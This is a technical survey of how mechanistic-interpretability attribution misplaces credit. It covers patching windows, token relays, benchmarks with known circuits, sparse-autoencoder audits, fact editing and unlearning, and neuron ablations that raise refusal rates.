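| Working layers | Window width | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 | Centre 5 | Centre 6 | Centre 7 | Centre 8 |
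|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 together | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 together | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, patching single layers has no effect, a window of three peaks at layer 5, and a window of five gives a plateau over centres 4 to 6. The plateau comes from the window's width. If an effect requires patching s consecutive layers together, a window of w layers produces it at w − s + 1 centres, so an effect that requires only one layer gives a plateau ten centres wide with a window of ten. Wider windows therefore locate the layers less precisely. A window of five on the first network also gives the same results as a window of three on the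 second, but trying several widths distinguishes the two networks.

Varying the window width doesn't always help. If the output depends on layers 4 and 6 but layer 5 is idle, the results match the first three rows at every width, and the three-layer window has its peak at layer 5. Restoring layers 4 and 6 without layer 5 can reveal this. So can patching layer 5's corrupted contribution into the clean run, which destroys the output if all three layers matter and has no effect if layer 5 is idle.

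Patching the running sum in the first network gives different scores again, 0 up to layer 5 and 1 from layer 6 onwards, which makes layer 6 look solely responsible.

### How much windows exaggerate

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. They patched at the subject's last token and summed the single-layer effects over a window, such as layers 2 to 6 for a window of five centred on layer 4. Restoring the layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the summed effects did. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original method, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

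This ratio would be infinite in the network that needs layers 4, 5 and 6 together, because each layer has zero effect on its own. It would be 1 if the layers contributed independently. In GPT-2 XL, the separate effects add up to between 57% and 71% of the joint peak, so most of that peak doesn't require the layers to work together. Patching one layer at a time produced only a fairly weak peak at layer 15, and patching windows of several layers amplified it.

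Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the excess. The layers in a window may jointly perform a step that no single layer can perform, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from flowing through the window. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the excess may also come from measuring probability. Suppose two layers each raise the model's raw score for "Paris" by 1 and don't interact at all. While the probability of "Paris" is small, each increase multiplies it by about 2.7. The layers' separate effects sum to about 3.4 times the starting probability, but together the layers add about 6.4 times, nearly 1.9 times as much, even though their effects on the raw score just add up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also tested the difference in raw scores between the right and wrong answers.

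Adding five neighbouring effects blurs them over five layers, so the summed curve has no better resolution than the joint one. Only the single-layer curve avoids this blur. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with it and using windows only when single layers have small effects. A window's score should then be reported as the score of the whole window.

The size of the peak also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. With a window of five layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject with a similar one (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower) produced hardly any. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways its training didn't prepare it for. On the indirect-object task, for example, the heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right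 name, but with noise they gave it only 0.26 and gave 0.21 to the other name. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that peaks found with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

### Windows in two studies from 2026

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They made pairs of charts that differed in one respect, such as a bar's height or the legend's colours, and copied activations from one chart's run into the other's. They scored recovery on the usual scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

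Niu and colleagues patched the running sum at single layers and then in windows of two and four layers. The windows generally restored more, as one would expect when replacing more of the network's states. The researchers treat the increase as accumulated recovery and warn that it isn't evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing. A second patch can add to the recovery even though the first has already restored the sum, because attention between the two layers can bring corrupted information back from other positions, which the second patch then removes.

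At every window width, restoration from the legend faded at earlier layers than restoration from the bars or the axis. This is a sensible use of windows, because the conclusion concerns broad stretches of the network and doesn't depend on one width.

Zhu and colleagues varied the size of a different kind of window, made up of the tokens near the answer whose states they replaced. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens and the whole sequence, and chose 8 because its curve of scores across layers agreed best with a consensus. The agreement for 8 tokens was at least 0.99 in all six models, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

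Agreement with the consensus is weak evidence that 8 is the right width, because the consensus was the median of the curves for the five limited windows and 8 is the middle width. If the scores change steadily as the window grows, the curve for 8 is the median, so it must agree with the consensus almost perfectly. The comparison shows that the choice of width matters, since agreement fell to between 0.82 and 0.90 for windows of 32 tokens. Showing which window locates the behaviour correctly would require a network in which the correct location is already known.

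### Early patches and late failures

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible when typos and similar errors make a language model fail. They took examples that a model answered correctly when clean but incorrectly when perturbed, and replaced the perturbed hidden state at one layer with the clean one. Recovery was highest at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B.

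They also measured how far the errors moved the hidden states at each layer, and compared examples that failed with examples that survived. In Phi-3.5, the two groups looked almost the same up to layer 14 for most types of error. The difference developed in layers 20 to 27 and was largest in layers 28 to 32.

These results are compatible. A typo enters at the bottom of the network, so cleaning the state there can prevent the failure even if it takes shape many layers later. The method may also favour early layers when a model writes a long solution. To generate each new token, the model uses stored activations of the prompt from every layer. If the patch is applied only while the model processes the prompt, an early patch cleans nearly all of these activations, while a late one cleans few.

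Labiosa and colleagues used two controls that other studies could copy. The first, patching every layer at once, estimates the most that patching can restore. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if this restored at least 80% of the failed examples, and three of the five models in their main comparison fell short. The second, patching in random noise, gives a baseline. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, clean patches restored 73.1% of failures in the first third of the layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last third, while random patches restored 20.5%. Random patches therefore match nearly half the apparent recovery in the last third. The early layers still show the most recovery, but the raw percentages overstate how much the clean information contributed.

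In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, layers where errors moved the hidden state most tended to be those where patching helped least, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. Because adjacent layers have similar scores, Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers, so a smooth curve with more than 30 points can provide very little evidence about individual layers.

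### Tokens that pass information on

Attention moves information between token positions, and a patch can find it at any stop on the way. Suppose, treating "Eiffel Tower" as one token, that a model recognises the landmark there in layer 3. A head in layer 10 copies the result to "is", and a head in layer 20 copies it from there to "in", where the model predicts the next word. Patching the residual stream at one position then gives these scores:

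| Patched position | Up to layer 9 | Layers 10 to 19 | From layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "is" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "in" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The word "is" gets full credit at ten layers although it has nothing to do with the landmark. As with any routing component, this credit correctly describes the route the information takes, but it would be leakage if read as showing where the model recognises the tower. The table also shows exactly where the two copying steps happen, but it doesn't show the effect of layer 3. Patching "Eiffel Tower" before layer 3 works just as well as patching it afterwards, because layer 3 then repeats its computation on a clean input.

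The chart-reading models show a similar pattern. When Niu and colleagues swapped two series in the legend, patching the legend's image tokens restored the answer best in early layers. In middle layers, patching the series name in the written question worked best, and in later layers the final prompt token became more important. The question was identical in both runs, so its tokens could only have acquired the difference from the image.

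Something similar may happen within a single bar. Niu and colleagues changed a bar's height and patched either the image tokens around its top or those covering the unchanged part below. Depending on the model and on how they selected the tokens, patching the top tokens restored 0.78 to 0.94, and patching the unchanged part restored 0.33 to 0.49. The tokens in the unchanged part may have received information about the height from elsewhere in the image. Some of their effect may also come from tokens that straddle the boundary, because the selection included every token that overlapped the region.

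The choice of measure also affects how credit is divided between tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens in GPT-2 XL, adding up the effects over all layers. When they replaced the subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by the difference in raw scores. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger total by probability but the smaller one by the difference in raw scores.

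### Finding where the information came from

Testing whether a position merely relays information requires intervening in two places. In the landmark example, an experimenter could restore "Eiffel Tower" at layer 5 while keeping "is" corrupted at layer 10. The answer would no longer recover, which would show that the effect of the first position passes through the second.

Niu and colleagues ran this test by restoring the legend at an early layer and then resetting the series name in the question to its corrupted state at a deeper layer. They chose both layers using 100 questions and measured the effect on 400 others from different charts.

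| Position reset after restoring the legend | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.967 |
| Series name in the question | 0.701 | 0.541 |
| Category name in the question | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| Bars for the queried category | 0.909 | 0.967 |
| Bars for another category | 0.910 | 0.967 |

Resetting the series name removed 23% of the legend's effect in one model and 44% in the other, while resetting the control positions made little difference. The series name therefore relays part of the effect. The rest may travel by other routes, or later layers may read the legend again and copy the information back to the series name.

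Path patching is more precise because it restores a single connection. The experimenter gives one component the clean version of what another sends it and leaves its other inputs unchanged. In the landmark example, this would change only what the head in layer 10 reads from "Eiffel Tower". If the answer recovers, the information in "is" came from "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda's ordinary patching of single heads missed most of the heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object circuit, and they conclude that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive inspection by hand. They missed the copying heads partly because they corrupted the repeated name. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, almost all their methods found those heads.

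A position can also both relay a piece of information and compute with it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. A single attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 then compare the two numbers at that position.

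To check which neurons compare the numbers, the researchers patched the combined information about both numbers while holding selected neurons at their unpatched values. Holding 12 neurons fixed, six in each layer, greatly weakened the patch's effect. The second number's position thus relays the first number's size and is also where the comparison originates. The neurons in layer 14 mostly compare numbers within limited ranges, and those in layer 15 combine the results. A window covering both MLPs would merge these two steps.

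When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3 rather than 60. The activations carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then looked up the first number in its own prompt. The researchers therefore scored patches by how much they raised 3 relative to 10, the prompt's original answer, because a patch that only carried 60 across could not raise that score.

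## Tests on networks whose working parts are known

In an ordinary network, researchers have no independent record of which units produce an output. Ablation results can be misleading when backup components compensate for the removed unit, and several attribution methods can give the same wrong answer. To prove that an attribution score is wrong, researchers need a network made so that they already know which parts produce its output.

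To get a network whose working parts are known, researchers can write a small network's weights by hand or train a network so that chosen units perform chosen steps. They can also plant a feature in the training data that a model must use to be accurate, or write new information into chosen neurons of an existing model. The masked VGG network and the disconnected image grids instead guaranteed that certain positions had no influence.

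### Planted features and injected text

In an early test of this kind, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They altered part of every picture with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A classifier that does well on new pictures must be using the alteration or its absence, so nearly all the credit should fall on the area where the alteration can appear.

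Of 100 networks trained this way, 70% reached over 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested on them consistently put nearly all the credit in the right area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit in the right areas, which covered 40% of the picture. The methods were often better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that a prediction depended on a watermark being absent. This test measures how much credit is misplaced, but not how far from the right area it lands.

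A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed that some credit goes to uninformative words that look just like the informative ones. In half of each beer review, they changed every article to "a" or "the" according to the label. In the other half, they chose between the two at random, so those articles carried no information about the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the classifier's attention on average and the random ones about 12.6%, though each group made up about 4% of the words.

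These attention weights are hard to interpret because the classifier runs a recurrent network over the review in both directions before applying attention. The state at a random "the" may therefore contain information from the informative articles, much as a transformer's grass tokens can contain information about a dog. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words and classify the review from those words alone, which prevents this mixing. One version, trained by reinforcement learning, still selected some random articles and missed informative ones.

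Planted features show which parts of the input matter, but not which units process them. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang and colleagues wrote a new piece of text into a small set of a language model's weights, then checked whether five methods could find those weights. Methods adapted from network pruning did well. In a companion test on text that models had memorised during ordinary training, even the successful methods found neurons that were not specific to one text.

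The injection test measures how many of the chosen weights a method finds, so it doesn't show whether the method's wrong picks were close to those weights. The network may also need other neurons to output the new text. As with modules that route a signal, crediting those neurons would be an error only if the goal is to find where the information was stored.

### A circuit trained into a network

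The most systematic comparison of methods for finding circuits is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), on which GIM did well. It includes four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (which the prompt states), and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

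To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces the activations on all other connections with values from a second prompt. If m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two prompts' answers, then

faithfulness of a circuit = ( m(circuit) − m(no connections) ) ÷ ( m(full model) − m(no connections) ).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, gives a curve. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1 (lower is better).

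Nobody has a complete list of the responsible connections in these four models, so Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model, with six layers of four heads each, to implement a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They used the training method of InterpBench, a collection of networks with built-in circuits. This method pushes the network to respond as the designed circuit would to swapped activations in the assigned units, and not to respond to swaps elsewhere.

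Knowing the correct circuit made it possible to calculate AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. The table shows AUROC alongside CMD for the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients along activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
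| Attribution patching, average activation as reference | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimised constant as reference | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, second prompt as reference | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients along inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients for single neurons | 0.62 | 0.27 |
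| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching for single neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC, 0.28, on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it can do poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each connection alone. But fewer examples would mostly add noise, which should push AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. The ranking must have put the circuit's connections below the others. Perhaps it used signed scores, which would put connections with strong negative effects last.

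The small differences in AUROC probably don't mean much. A random ranking should score about 0.5 but scored 0.44 here, so chance can evidently shift the result by several hundredths. The test also covered only one small network on one task.

Some of the disagreement between the columns comes from the choice of reference. The CMD test replaces activations with values from the second prompt, so it favours methods that use the same reference. Attribution patching did slightly better on the known circuit and far worse on GPT-2 small when it used an average activation as the reference. A method's rank on a built network therefore only weakly predicts its rank on a trained language model, at least by this measure.

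### Why faithfulness can hide leakage

Adding an idle connection to a circuit leaves its output unchanged, so its only cost is the extra size. For example, take a network with 1,000 connections, of which ten each contribute a tenth of the output and the rest do nothing. One method ranks the ten working connections first. Another method ranks ten idle neighbours first and the working connections next. Using MIB's ten sizes gives these scores:

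| Measure | Working connections first | Idle neighbours first |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| CMD | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the top ten | 100% | 0% |

The second method's top ten are all wrong, yet its CPR and CMD are almost as good as the first method's. Both measures use a linear scale for circuit size, so half the scale covers circuits that contain at least half of the network. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, almost all from the last step, where the circuit grows from half the network to the whole.

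AUROC also stays high despite the mistake, because 980 of the 990 idle connections still rank below the working ones. The mistake shows up only in precision, the share of the top-ranked connections that belong to the circuit. An attribution method can therefore have a high AUROC on an InterpBench model and still leak a lot of credit to a few neighbours.

None of these measures shows where the misplaced credit went. The known circuit would make that easy to check, for example by counting how many wrongly credited connections share a component with a correct one. If most do, and random errors rarely would, the method is spreading credit to neighbours.

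### Learning the ranking

In September 2026, a new method took first place on MIB's leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores themselves by gradient descent while leaving the model's weights fixed. (Arora also led the study of neuron circuits described earlier.) Each unit starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of units.
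2. Give each unit i a mask value σ(s_i + c), where s_i is its score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose the constant c so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit's activation replaced by a mixture of its ordinary value and its value from the second prompt. The mask value is the share of the ordinary value.
4. Measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer, and adjust the scores to increase this.

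With three units whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Because the budget changes at each step, one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes. Earlier methods that learned a mask needed a separate training run for each size.

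On the leaderboard's secret test set, the method's average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR, partly for its linear scale, and propose a measure called compactness. It is the share of test cases in which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Such a scale would help in the example with ten idle neighbours, where the average faithfulness would be 0.80 for the accurate ranking and 0.62 for the other. Their results on MIB's validation set were:

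| Method | Components: CPR | Components: compactness | Connections: CPR | Connections: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Learned mask at one size (pruning) | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 0.56 |

Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR, but integrated gradients does about as well on compactness for components and better for connections. Choosing small budgets more often raises Matryoshka attribution's compactness for connections to about 0.92, which closes most of the gap, and lowers its CPR only to 6.29.

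A CPR of 6.59 is an extreme case of the overshoot that CPR rewards, because the training favours circuits that omit connections that work against the answer. For components, a version without the learning scored 1.33 on CPR and 0.47 on compactness, so learning raised CPR by more than half but barely changed compactness. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from separating helpful components from harmful ones, and less from finding a small set that produces the answer. Neither measure compares the ranking with a known circuit, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much credit the method leaks.

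### Weights that exist only because features overlap

Arora and colleagues tested their method against known answers in a replica of the toy model that *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses to study how superposition affects a network's weights. If a network stores features in overlapping directions, a weight meant for one feature also acts on others. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) used earlier, an output that reads the first feature with a weight of 1 also reads the second with an effective weight of 0.8, even if the second feature is irrelevant to that output. A perfect dictionary of features would not remove this interference weight, because it lies in the connection between features.

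In the replica, the correct answer is

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1),

where x holds 128 inputs, y holds 128 outputs and A is a known table of weights. The inputs and outputs form eight groups of 16, and A connects only members of the same group. Most of its entries are zero even within a group. The network must learn this rule while squeezing the 128 inputs through 16 dimensions, using a fixed matrix W_down to compress them and a learned matrix W_up to produce the outputs. The effective weights are U = W_up W_down. U has 16,384 entries, of which only about 200 should differ from zero. But a matrix that passes through 16 dimensions has little freedom, so many of the others are not zero either.

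The attribution task is to pick out the real weights. Olah and colleagues tried simple scores, such as a weight's size, or that size multiplied by a measure of how active the weight's input is when its output is active. They compared these scores with the change in the network's error after removing one weight at a time. Arora and colleagues added Matryoshka attribution and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path, and both did far better than the simple scores.

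The version of integrated gradients was best at recovering the nonzero entries of A, but Matryoshka attribution was best when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring weights and measured the network's error. Some of its selections had a lower error than the whole network, because they left out interference weights that did harm and kept ones that happened to help.

A helpful interference weight reduces the error, so credit for it correctly describes the trained network but not the rule the network was meant to learn. Precision against A counts all such credit as wrong but doesn't show where it went. That could be worked out in the toy model, since W_down shows which inputs overlap. Nobody has the table A for a language model, so the only tests available there are the ones that remove weights and measure the error, and these can't distinguish a real connection from a helpful interference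 weight.

### Dictionary entries that match a feature but never respond to it

The toy model of interference weights takes the features as given. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the July 2026 audit of sparse autoencoders, tests whether a dictionary has found them. Its toy model squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions, represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. A sparse autoencoder with 128 entries then tries to recover the 22. After removing the entry that best matches a feature, the audit computes

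specificity = drop in the target feature's output ÷ average absolute change in all the other features' outputs.

A value near 1 means that the target moved about as much as the others. The median was 134 for an autoencoder that keeps four active entries per input and 68 for a poorer one that keeps 13.

In the better autoencoder, all 22 features had a matching entry with a cosine of at least 0.9. But for two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, removing the entry had no effect because it was never active when the feature was present. This happened because features 1 and 8 point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998, and the autoencoder covers both with entry 78, which points along feature 1. The comparison ignores sign, so entry 78 counts as a near-perfect match for both features. But since activations can't be negative, it responds to feature 1 every time and never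 to feature 8.

Anyone who labelled entry 78 "feature 8" would find that it gets no credit on inputs where feature 8 alone produces the output. Yet pushing the entry in the negative direction raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. Steering successfully with an entry therefore doesn't show that the entry is active when its supposed feature is present, as it must be to receive an attribution score.

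Features that pass the cosine test can still have entries without causal effect, but this is much rarer than the audit's abstract states. The abstract puts the share at up to 77% in the poorer autoencoder. According to the detailed account, 17 of the 22 closest matches (77%) never became active, but only one of those 17 had passed the test. In a later run with fixed computing settings, 18 features passed and three of them (17%) had inactive entries. The better autoencoder's figure was two of 22 in both runs.

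Specificity also measures only how much of the effect is misplaced, not where it goes. If an ablation lowers the target by 1, lowers one other feature by 0.31 and leaves the other 30 alone, the average change in the other features is 0.01 and the specificity is 100. That score looks excellent, although one neighbour changed by nearly a third as much as the target. Reporting the largest change among the other features, and which feature it was, would reveal this without extra runs.

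The audit then applied the same procedure to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so the audit estimated each one from the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept. Only seven concepts had a matching entry, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of those entries was never active. The median specificity was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3.

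That is far from 134, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 test measures side effects on words associated with the other concepts, and its directions are only estimates. A single dictionary entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The entry might have many meanings, or the estimated directions might share something unrelated to the concepts. We could tell which in the toy model because its features are known, but we can't check this way in GPT-2.

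## What leakage does to claims about where a behaviour sits

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary language model, but people still rely on attribution scores when they edit a model's weights, choose neurons to remove, or steer with a feature. Misplaced credit causes different problems in each case.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Causal tracing suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, and Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory. A subject such as the Eiffel Tower produces an input vector k, and the layer adds Wk to the residual stream. ROME changes W to W + uvᵀ, so the layer now adds

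(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + u(v · k).

The extra term is large when k matches v, as it should for the Eiffel Tower, and small for most other subjects. The vector u pushes the model towards the new answer, such as "Rome".

If tracing scores show where to edit a fact, ROME should work best at layers with high scores. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They edited nine of its 28 layers in turn and measured

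rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the rewrite score correlated at −0.13 with the tracing score for the same fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

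A ceiling effect partly explains these results. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Changing the width of the tracing window made no real difference, so blur from wide windows can't be the main explanation.

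They suggest instead that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose layers 4, 5 and 6 each add 1 to the score for "Paris". An edit that adds 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer whether it is at layer 3 or layer 20, as long as later layers don't change it. The tracing scores could then accurately show where the model recalls the fact without helping anyone choose which layer to edit.

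It also follows that a successful edit is weak evidence for a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a well-known experiment that made the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original researchers chose the heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. When Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

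But the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so they may have been poor vectors for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of every attention layer. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that could each produce the full effect. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with truthfulness, but the edits don't show that truthfulness is located in them.

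### Editing research in 2026

Some researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the run of adjacent layers with the highest total tracing score in each model. But the traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". These are only single examples, but such shifts are easy to explain if several neighbouring layers have almost the same score, because a small change in the prompt can then change which layer scores highest.

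*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at the layer that worked best for it, found by trying every layer. In three language models and five datasets, the fixed layer was usually almost as good. It should have worked badly if each fact had its own best place to edit. The largest gaps were on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact scored 0.89. Layers chosen by tracing scored only 0.69.

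Datta and colleagues could also use gradients to predict which layers would be good to edit, without making any edits. Their method uses the gradients for both the old answer and the new one, whereas tracing measures only how the model recalls the old one. Attribution can therefore help an editor if it scores the change the editor wants to make.

The relation between tracing and editing also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing scores and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with low tracing scores. Gradient attribution and ablation agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault specific to tracing doesn't explain the weak correlation in Dream.

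Much of the argument about whether knowledge is localised comes from treating three claims as one: that someone can read the information from a few units, that intervening on those units changes the behaviour, and that changing the weights there is a good way to edit it. Hase and colleagues' results show that the second doesn't imply the third. Researchers have compared these two claims fairly often but rarely compared either with the first, and nobody seems to have tested all three rigorously on the same facts.

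### Erasing a fact

Location may matter more when the goal is to remove information permanently. An edit can lower the probability of an answer by suppressing it, without changing the weights that store it. Hase and colleagues used the model's output to measure erasure, so they couldn't distinguish suppression from removal.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. For each of six groups of people, they let training change only a chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew which weights held each group's details. They then tested how well unlearning methods could remove three groups' details and keep the other three. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details had changed more than a weight outside that set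 (0.5 is chance level).

On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although its outputs suggested almost complete removal. A simple method given the correct weights scored 0.915. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them again for the removed addresses. The method given the correct weights leaked the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well. The chosen weights were also scattered at random, which probably makes them harder to find than weights that store a fact after ordinary training.

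Other results are more favourable to tracing. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes removing knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text. Updating the MLP layers with the highest tracing scores removed much of this knowledge while preserving the rest. Updating random or low-ranked layers removed it only by badly damaging what the model was supposed to keep. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them barely removed anything. Tracing was therefore useful for choosing between MLP layers but misleading about attention. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reasonably treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of weights to update.

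### Choosing neurons

Anyone who removes neurons by score needs the scores to identify the right ones, or at least a set that works. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested seven ways of ranking neurons in five language models. They defined a neuron as one row of a weight matrix, the weights that produce one output of a linear layer, and removed it by setting the row to zero.

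If a ranking is good, removing its lowest-ranked rows should do little harm. The researchers measured harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also checked how stable each ranking was by computing it from 8 text samples and again from 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
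|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Stability shows only that a ranking doesn't depend much on the sample. A method that always gives half of a neuron's credit to its neighbour makes the same mistake every time, so its ranking can be stable and still wrong. The attribution methods did much better, but not well enough for removing 30% of the rows. Even the combined ranking resulted in a perplexity above the 40 to 52 range at which Eswar and colleagues describe a model's abilities as collapsing.

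The second part of the study was about refusing harmful requests. The researchers looked for rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests more than with similar harmless ones, and excluded rows that seemed important for language in general. With the remaining rows zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% to 95% of harmful requests about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matching harmless ones.

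To test whether removing any rows from the same layers would have had the same effect, the researchers removed the same number of random rows from each layer, using three random sets for each type of request. The attributed rows here come from layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Type of request | Rows removed | Refusal rate, attributed rows | Refusal rate, random rows (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
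| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
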